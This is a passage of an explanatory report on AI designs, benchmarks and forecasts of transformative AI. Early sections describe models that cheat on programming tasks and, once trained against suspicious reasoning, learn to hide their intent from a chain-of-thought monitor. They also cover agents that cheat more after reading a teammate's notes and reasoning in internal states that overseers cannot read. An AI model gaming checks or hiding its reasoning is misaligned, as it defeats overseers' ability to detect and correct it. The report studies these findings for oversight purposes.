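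Under Bengio and colleagues' proposal, people could still use agents, with a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action an agent proposes and blocks the action if the chance is too high. Firms whose agents make expensive mistakes would have their own reasons to buy such a guardrail, and governments could require it for dangerous uses. In laboratory science, where experiments take weeks, waiting an hour for a person's approval adds little delay.

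That answer is reasonable for power stations and drug trials, but much weaker where agents must act within seconds. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of them, someone must handle 100 interruptions a day, while a competitor without a guardrail has none. The guardrail must also be capable enough to predict what the agent's plans would lead to, and the 2025 paper is a research plan that does not present a working system able to do this.

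A system without goals would help most against the risk of AI escaping human control. It would do less to prevent misuse, since an honest answer about a virus is as useful to an attacker as to a doctor. Somebody could also turn it into a crude agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and having a simple program carry out the answers. Its operators would therefore still have to control who can use it and what each user can ask.

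### Reasoning that people can read

People and other models can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested how useful this is in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). A weaker model that read a stronger model's reasoning caught 95% of the stronger model's systematic cheating on programming tasks, while a monitor that saw only the actions and final answers caught 60%. But when the researchers trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing down its intentions.

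Designers have a reason to move away from reasoning in words, because a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model that feeds this state straight back into itself instead of writing out each step. This method did better than written reasoning on logic problems that required searching through alternatives, but worse on school arithmetic. If later versions did better on every task, a company that insisted on readable reasoning would be giving up performance.

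Reasoning can be hidden because outsiders lack access to it or because nobody knows how to interpret it. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that Astra's adapter preserves, but OpenAI may be able to read it, and a law or a contract could give auditors access. Access wouldn't help auditors understand thousands of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Astra's notes fall between these two cases. An entry such as "14+=(59,11)" refers to the position of a control, which a patient person could work out for one game but not for a million.

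Readable reasoning helps people catch AI that acts against its owner's wishes and judge whether an impressive answer is right. It does not stop an owner who wants to use the model to do harm.

### Models that keep learning

One large advantage of freezing a model is that a company can be reasonably sure its customers will get the same model it tested. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to write racist messages. A modern system that kept learning would be harder to corrupt so crudely, but it could still change after it was tested. If 1,000 companies each have a copy that keeps learning, the copies soon diverge, and testing the original becomes less and less useful for predicting how any of them will behave. Sharing what they learn would keep the copies alike, but it would also spread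 anything bad that one copy learned to all the others.

Silver and Sutton see advantages too. An agent that keeps learning could notice that people are unhappy with it and change, while one that has stopped learning would repeat the same mistake. They also think that learning from the physical world would slow AI down, because the results of an action take time to appear. They accept that agents acting for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents which learn less from human writing may be harder to understand.

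Memory changes behavior too, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Vaid's agents cheated far more after reading a teammate's file, even though their connections never changed. But an operator can read and delete a file, while nobody can yet reliably find and remove a bad habit among billions of connections. If notes turn out to be enough for most jobs, companies could get much of the benefit of continual learning while keeping a model they can test.

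### Who can afford it

If the strongest AI needs enormous computing power, a few companies and governments will control it. Others can inspect these organizations, count their chips and perhaps restrain what they do, but the organizations would also have a great deal of power over everyone else. If a small team can run equally strong AI, more people will have that power and the ability to do harm with it.

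Evidence from 2026 on whether today's designs are enough is mixed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, with no single technique accounting for the score. Six months earlier, the best models in the world had scored under 10%, although on a different set of games. The system ran for nine hours on a single graphics card, without internet access. To make it fit on the card, Frieder took an open model with 176 billion connections, removed parts of it, and stored most of the rest at very low precision.

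However, Frieder didn't have to train that model from scratch, because a large company had already paid to train it and given it away. A small team can therefore run and improve a model it could never have built. This dependence lets large developers choose which models spread, but they can't undo a release once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

Some designs might not need a large company. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million connections, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short rules that explain the examples in each puzzle, and a person can read every step. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. The leading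 language models now score above 90% on that test, and neither small system can write a letter. The two systems show that reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles doesn't require a giant model, but they don't show that research or office work can be done without one.

Case and Danger think that cheap, readable AI would improve security and keep power from concentrating. Their argument is good for surveillance and political control, since citizens would depend less on a few firms or on the state. But the low cost is alarming when it comes to biological weapons, and being able to read a program's reasoning offers no protection when the reader is the attacker. Whether society should hope for such designs depends on which of these dangers is larger.

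## What evidence would narrow the range

People who disagree about which AI systems could transform society should also expect different things over the next few years. If they do, events can show who is closer to the truth. But many of the most publicized results barely help settle the dispute, because all sides expected them.

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the view that automating AI research would be enough to transform society. She then learns of a result that had a 60% chance of occurring if the view is true and a 30% chance if it is false. In 200 situations like hers, the result would occur in 60 of the 100 where the view is true and 30 of the 100 where it is false. The view is true in 60 of the 90 cases with the result, so she should now give it about a 67% chance. Even an impressive result should leave her at 50% if it was equally likely either way.

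The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(result, if the view is true) / P(result, if it is false)

The last fraction is 2 in this example. Someone who began at 10% would rise only to 18%, so two people can both update correctly on the same result and still disagree. A second, independent result of equal strength would take the first person from 67% to 80%, but three coding tests that reward the same skill provide little more evidence than one.

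In six months, the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This progress is remarkable, but it is almost useless for choosing between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and that of *AI 2027*. Both expected AI to match experts on most benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so the result is about equally likely under either view.

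It helps to write down the probabilities before the result comes in, because afterwards readers can interpret weak productivity figures as proof that AI matters little or as the dip before a surge, depending on what they already believed. More than one view could also be right. Automated research and expert codebreaking might each be enough to transform society, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

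### What benchmarks miss

Benchmarks are cheap and quick, and anyone can repeat them, but they become less useful over time. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts' score of about 90%. Leading models then all scored in the high 80s, so the test no longer distinguished between them. Sarma and colleagues recount that GPT-4 could also guess missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the questions had been in its training data.

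Ownership can be a problem too. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. In October 2026 Epoch AI published ratings of one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. Mantell and Stewart report that it had too little information to judge four others.

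### How long a task AI can finish

METR's "time horizon" is probably the most influential benchmark result. METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks against the clock. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve to each agent's results, which has this form:

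P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 0.8, for example, the agent succeeds at 25% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 21 minutes.

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and the chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a "two-hour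 task" means two hours for a new contractor, not for the person who wrote the code.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which means it a little more than tripled each year. In November 2026 METR published a major update that used much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold a year. If this continued, the horizon would be about ten weeks of work in late 2027 and two years of work in late 2028.

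The exact horizons are uncertain, partly because long tasks are expensive to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a reported horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92.

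The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts a forecast date by only about four months.

AI time horizons can grow steadily even if ability does not. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

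The kinds of tasks AI can do would distinguish the views better than another doubling of its time horizon. In the November update, models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI that ran its own research program would need this kind of judgment. In September, METR (2026) had likewise found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. If a later model designed tests that METR's staff wanted to use, that would be much better evidence for the research view than a ten-week time horizon.

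Testing the view that only broadly capable AI could transform society requires comparing performance across more fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to fields such as self-driving and ordinary computer use. The horizons also grew exponentially there, but their lengths differed greatly, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the bottleneck argument is right, the shortest horizons should matter most.

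### Work that somebody wanted done

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

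Some of the rise may come from the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety had also improved, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high score. But a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months is far too large to dismiss. It doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelancers' work, because test projects come with a complete brief, while a freelancer may spend half the week finding out what the client wants.

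The index becomes more useful when compared with freelancers' earnings, because neither figure alone could test the view that use decides the impact. If the index reached 90% and earnings in the same fields hardly moved for years, that would favor this view. If earnings instead collapsed within months, that would count heavily against the view.

Epoch AI has tested AI on its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, researcher Anson Ho describes trying to hand some of his regular tasks to AI agents. The agents failed at all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. In October 2026, his colleagues tried six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

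*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a repeat of the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main finding. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

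The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark results is a strong reason not to infer job performance from a benchmark index. But the test covered only eleven tasks from one research group, so it provides little evidence about work in a law firm and none about work in a hospital ward. Epoch's employees have an advantage in judging the answers because they know what good work at Epoch looks like, but they may also mark down an answer that is merely different from theirs.

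### Trials with people

To find out how much AI helps people, researchers need to compare people's work with and without it, because tests of AI by itself can't show this. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

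The models from that trial are long out of date, so the 19% is of historical interest. The participants' mistaken belief still matters because it suggests that any self-reported estimate of how much AI speeds people up, including the informal reports of a twelvefold gain at Anthropic, may be wrong about the size of the effect and even its direction.

METR tried to follow up but had trouble measuring how long tasks took, because developers now run several agents at once, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains. If someone supervises three agents for an hour and all three finish, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes. Relying on volunteers can also distort the results, because developers who depend on AI may refuse to join a trial where they might have to work without it, and they probably gain the most from it.

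A newer design avoids both difficulties by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model fine-tuning program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

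This shows that newer models help more, at least on one task with a clear numerical score. It can't show how either group would have done without AI, or whether AI helps with choosing the task, which is often the harder part of research. Results can also reverse between tasks. In a trial at Boston Consulting Group that Sarma and colleagues cite, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them.

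Trials also usually miss the benefits of reorganizing work around a new tool, because they change the tool and leave the organization as it was. A similar trial of the electric motor in 1900 would have missed most of its eventual benefit.

### What happens outside the test

Field data show what organizations do in practice, which trials leave out. But nobody assigns AI to organizations at random, and interest rates, wars and new laws also affect them during the same period, so separating AI's effect from everything else takes years of data.

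Companies have started to publish figures on how well AI does their own staff's work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these figures with METR's trend. He estimated that the trend implies a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best models of September 2026, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's in-house data and about nine minutes in Google's. He also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

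The gap is more than a hundredfold, and part of it may have mundane causes. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of benchmark scores, not from METR's own tests of those models. Employees also give AI some tasks that nobody could do, whereas benchmark designers try to remove impossible ones. But impossible tasks would have to be very common to explain the difference between 26 hours and 12 minutes. The main cause is probably that in-house work is much messier than METR's tasks, with unclear goals and no automatic check. The in-house numbers are more relevant to whether AI can take over research.

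Other field data are harder to interpret. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, highlights data showing that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that cyber incidents were flat after the release of Claude Fable 5. The flat incident numbers are only slightly reassuring, because a few quiet months were likely in any case. If the probability of those quiet months was 0.7 assuming narrow abilities could transform society and 0.8 assuming they could not, someone who began with 50% confidence that they could should move to 47%.

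### Milestones that unlock others

Nobody can track every ability at every level of testing, so monitors have to choose which to follow. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes a method for choosing. Coal miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds first. An artificial canary is an AI milestone that gives a similar early warning.

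To find canaries, or early warning signs, Cremer and Whittlestone ask experts to list the milestones on the way to an outcome such as high-level machine intelligence, and to draw an arrow from each milestone to any other it would help bring about. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary. One candidate was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations.

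Suppose a map linked AI capabilities to the tasks they would help make possible. It might link learning on the job to running an accounts department, managing a year-long research project and looking after a laboratory, but link winning at a new board game to nothing. Someone monitoring AI on a small budget should then watch for learning on the job, even though the game might make more headlines. The map would also show what else each task requires. Looking after a laboratory involves physical work, so an alarm about laboratories would be premature until robots improve.

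The method depends on experts drawing the right arrows, and they have drawn wrong ones before. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, though many people had thought this would require something like general intelligence. AI can also advance without reaching an expected milestone. Someone waiting for a new kind of memory inside the network would have missed the progress on ARC-AGI-3, which came partly from better record-keeping outside it. It seems safer to define a canary by what a system can do rather than how it does it.

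Sarma and colleagues suggest similar "reassessment triggers" for governments. They say planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI could complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. These triggers are sensible but need more precise definitions. The compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote would surely have taken one programmer more than several weeks, but it is unclear whether one success is enough or AI has to succeed most of the time. AI also makes more than 90% of code changes at Google, which passes the 50% mark if writing code counts as research, but may not if research includes choosing experiments.

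### What would favor each view

The table gives one set of observations for each view. Some of the thresholds are judgment calls.

| View | Would favor it | Would count against it | Present reading | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only broad ability is enough | Growth stays ordinary while AI excels at many tasks, then takes off once machines can do nearly all of them, including manual work | Economic growth above 10% a year for several years while most manual work still needs people | Fits so far: AI matches professionals on at most 41.3% of freelance projects, robots do few jobs, and growth is ordinary | Statistical agencies, test makers, robot makers |
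| Automating AI research is enough | Progress keeps speeding up although the supply of chips grows no faster | AI does nearly all the research, judgment included, and progress is no faster than before | Mixed: roughly a doubled pace at Anthropic, no significant speed-up at Google, weak judgment in METR's tests | AI companies, which publish only part of it |
| A few narrow abilities are enough | One ability changes life far outside its own field while AI is still poor at most jobs | Attackers and scientists have a powerful ability for years, and defenses or slow later steps absorb most of its effect | Unclear: serious flaws in software and cryptography, but no mass harm reported | Security firms, intelligence and health agencies, AI companies |
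| Use decides the impact | AI can do most jobs well, yet firms and public services take decades to change | Hospitals, banks and factories reorganize around AI within about five years | Fits so far: use is growing fast, while measured effects on productivity are small | Employers, statistical agencies, AI companies' usage records |

Two rows are both marked "fits so far" because ordinary economic growth in 2026 is what we would expect either if AI still lacks essential abilities or if it has them and firms are slow to adopt it. The two views lead to different expectations only once AI can do most jobs well. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about how fast AI will spread, which they think may stay unsettled until people see how systems that are much more capable cope with the obstacles to adoption.

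The research view is easier to test now, because its supporters expect a change inside a handful of companies before the rest of the economy changes. Testing it requires measuring how much progress the research produces as well as how much of the research AI does, since Google automated heavily without a speed-up.

The dispute about today's designs affects every row. Sarma and colleagues would check whether improvement in models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more carries over to unfamiliar kinds of problem. Better scores on familiar kinds wouldn't help settle the dispute, since both sides already expect them.

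### Evidence that stays private or comes too late

Much of the best evidence about AI research belongs to the companies that do it. Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's investigation at Anthropic because of the company's redactions. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the answer wasn't obvious even with full access. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

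Even accurate results are weaker evidence when a company chooses which ones to publish. If a company runs ten tests, each with a 10% chance of a striking result by luck alone, it will have at least one striking result to publish 65% of the time, even when there is no real effect. Readers who think it ran only one test will be far too impressed. Companies could avoid this by publishing a fixed set of measurements on a schedule, whether or not the results are favorable. Naam credits OpenAI with setting the standard for openness and thinks Anthropic should match it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies could share the most sensitive data, such as records of who or what wrote each change to the code, with a trusted consortium.

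Timing may be the harder problem. A careful trial can easily take a year to plan, run and publish. If the length of tasks that models can handle grows tenfold a year, the published results will describe models that could handle tasks only a tenth as long as the models in use by then can. The trial of novices in biology laboratories already has this problem.

Economic evidence takes even longer to arrive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The test is clear, but meeting it would take four years of growth at about 19% a year, and the one-year doubling could start right afterwards.

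The evidence worth waiting for, and the confidence needed to act, depend on the decision. Sarma and colleagues think help for displaced workers can follow what happens in the labor market, while safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, before the harm shows up in any statistics. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion, it is worth taking once the chance of that loss passes 5%. A government in that position would have reason to act long before its estimate reached 50%, so it doesn't need a result that raises the estimate from 50% to 67%.

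## How forecasters work without knowing which system matters

A government deciding whether a 5% chance of disaster justifies a precaution needs a way to estimate that chance. Nobody can calculate it from how the responsible AI system works, because that system may not exist yet and could take several forms. Forecasters instead ask about something they can define, such as a milestone, an amount of computing power or an event in the next few years, and which one they choose can shift the forecast date by decades.

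### Surveys that name a milestone

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues described what machines would be able to do without specifying how. AI Impacts, the research group that ran it, got replies from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, up from about 700 people and two venues in 2022. Some of them forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and others forecast full automation of labor. Each question came in two forms. The "fixed-probabilities" form asked for the year by which the milestone would be, say, 50% likely, and the "fixed-years" form asked how likely it would be by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, differences in framing can shift the date by 10 to 15 years, although someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both forms.

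Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years. But it reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for full automation, a gap of ten years. Most of the 69-year gap arises because the curve for full automation rises slowly, by 40 percentage points in 79 years. If everyone asked about full automation had given probabilities ten points higher, the 50% date would have been about 20 years earlier. The same change for HLMI would have moved its date by about five years.

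The two questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Grace and colleagues told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They first asked the other group about several particular occupations, which may have reminded people of jobs that are hard to automate. Some respondents may also have been thinking of adoption, despite the instructions. Because each person saw only one question, nobody had to explain why machines that could do every task would need another 69 years to do every job. The gap is therefore poor evidence that society will have seven decades between the two milestones.

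Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis, described in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled experts' answers about the full automation of tasks and of occupations. The median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the answers for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%, so a single date such as 2047 leaves out nearly all of the disagreement.

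*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports on a newer survey of more than 1,000 researchers, conducted in December 2024. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Respondents in 2023 had expected it to take 27 years, until about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The researchers knew a great deal about how models work, but that doesn't seem to have helped them predict when this would happen.

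In a still newer survey, more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The result suggests how worried they are, but it doesn't show forecasters which system the researchers expect to cause harm.

Forecasting websites such as Metaculus, which combine predictions from anyone who wants to take part, need milestones that people can check later. They replace "AGI" with a list of tests, and easier tests lead to earlier predicted dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

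One reader of AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 survey objected that AI could kill everyone without ever reaching HLMI or full automation of labor. The objection is sound if a few narrow abilities would be enough. A codebreaking system could do damage decades before machines can do other tasks, such as cutting hair, so a median date for "every task" would not help people anticipate that damage.

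### A guess at the computing power

In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra asked how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford that much. Since she didn't know what the model would be, she used six quantities from biology as guides, or "anchors", and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Computing power needed for training | Weight |
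|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About what a human brain uses between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | Enough to train a brain-sized neural network on tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | Enough to train a network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes, with slow feedback | 10% |
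| Evolution | About what all our ancestors' nervous systems used, back to the first animals with neurons | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that none of the anchors was right. For each anchor, Cotra estimated when falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms would make the training affordable. The overall forecast is a weighted average:

P(affordable by year Y) = Σ weight of anchor × P(affordable by year Y, if that anchor is right)

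The estimates range from about 10^24 operations for the plain lifetime figure to about 10^41 for the evolution figure. Karnofsky therefore described the method as a way to set bounds on the date. The median date was around 2050.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040, and Sarma and colleagues cite later analyses that put the central estimate near 2030. Algorithms account for much of the change. Cotra had assumed that they would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, which reduces it roughly 16-fold over a decade. Genewein and colleagues estimate a threefold gain each year, which would reduce it about 59,000-fold over the same period.

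By 2025, developers had used a hundred times as much computing power as the plain lifetime figure, but AI had not transformed society. Either that figure is too low, or there was enough computing power but something else was missing, such as the right training method or time for people to put the models to use. The method can't show which explanation is right. It also counts only training, while much of the recent progress has come from using more computation when people run a model. Sarma and colleagues add that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and that nobody has shown that matching it would produce general intelligence. Davidson's model and *GATE* kept computing power as the proxy but added the effects of AI on research and the economy.

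### Adding up the routes

Cotra could use a weighted average because her anchors are rival answers to one question, so if the lifetime anchor is right, the evolution anchor is wrong. More than one route to transformative AI could work, so forecasters have to combine their estimates for each route differently.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that by 2035 there is a 15% chance of a transformation through automated AI research, a 10% chance of one through broadly capable AI, and an 8% chance of one through a narrow ability. If the less likely routes succeed only in worlds where the likeliest one does too, the total is 15%. If the three are independent, it is:

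1 − (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.92) = 0.296, or about 30%

If no two of the three can happen together, the chances add up to 33%. If they overlap fully, raising each estimate by a third would only raise the total from 15% to 20%. Keeping the original estimates but treating the three as independent would double the 15%. The overlap therefore matters at least as much as the individual estimates, which are what people usually argue about.

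A shared cause is probably the most realistic case. Suppose all three routes need language models to keep improving, which has a 50% chance. If the models improve, the routes have independent chances of 30%, 20% and 16%. If they don't, none of the routes works. Each route still has its original overall chance of 15%, 10% or 8%, and the chance that at least one works is half of 53%, or about 26%. That is close to the figure for independent routes, but the forecaster should react to news differently. Learning that models will keep improving doubles the chance to 53%, and learning that they have stopped reduces it to zero. If the routes were independent, bad news about one would not change the chances of the other two.

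How to combine the chances of different routes also depends on the wording of the question. Only one route can be the first to transform society, so the chances of each being first can be added together. Anyone who combines them as if they were independent will get too low a total. Forecasters could prevent much of this confusion by stating how likely each route would be to succeed if another had failed.

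### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, breaks the problem into many smaller questions. Every month it surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", who did very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Recent rounds have covered robotics, security and the economy. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round on whether AI-driven research could cause an explosion of capabilities.

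One LEAP question is very close to Karnofsky's definition, because it concerns only effects. Panelists compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In April and May 2026, experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If level 9 is the threshold for transformative AI, the experts put the chance of reaching it by 2040 at about 35%, and the superforecasters put it at 31.5%.

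In the same round, experts also made forecasts about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. Someone with exactly these views would put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057.

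Asking what the panel will agree on gives the question a clear answer, but the forecast is then partly about the panelists' opinions. In an earlier round, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched reality. That isn't the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress, because a forecaster certain of slow progress might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

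People can check the panel's shorter-term forecasts, and those about AI's abilities have been too cautious. In spring, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. Experts gave models an even chance of handling an eight-hour task by 2030. METR's November update found that recent models were finishing tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 40-hour horizon at 50% success, the usual curve implies roughly seven hours at 80%.

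Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In his scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The panel's dates for AI abilities are therefore probably too late, but there is much less reason to think its forecasts of economic change are. The misses on abilities aren't independent, though, because one unexpectedly fast period would make dozens of forecasts wrong at once.

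LEAP panelists also forecast what would happen if AI progressed slowly or rapidly, so they don't first have to agree on which will happen. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

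These answers are useful for planning, but the rapid scenario combines every ability, so it can't show whether the extra risk comes from robots, automated research or skill at biology. A world where AI only assisted with most jobs but was superb at designing viruses would fit neither scenario.

The AI Futures Project instead bases its forecast on one route. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data on time horizons and partly because he had cut the horizon he thought such a system would need from three years of work to one. With horizons doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

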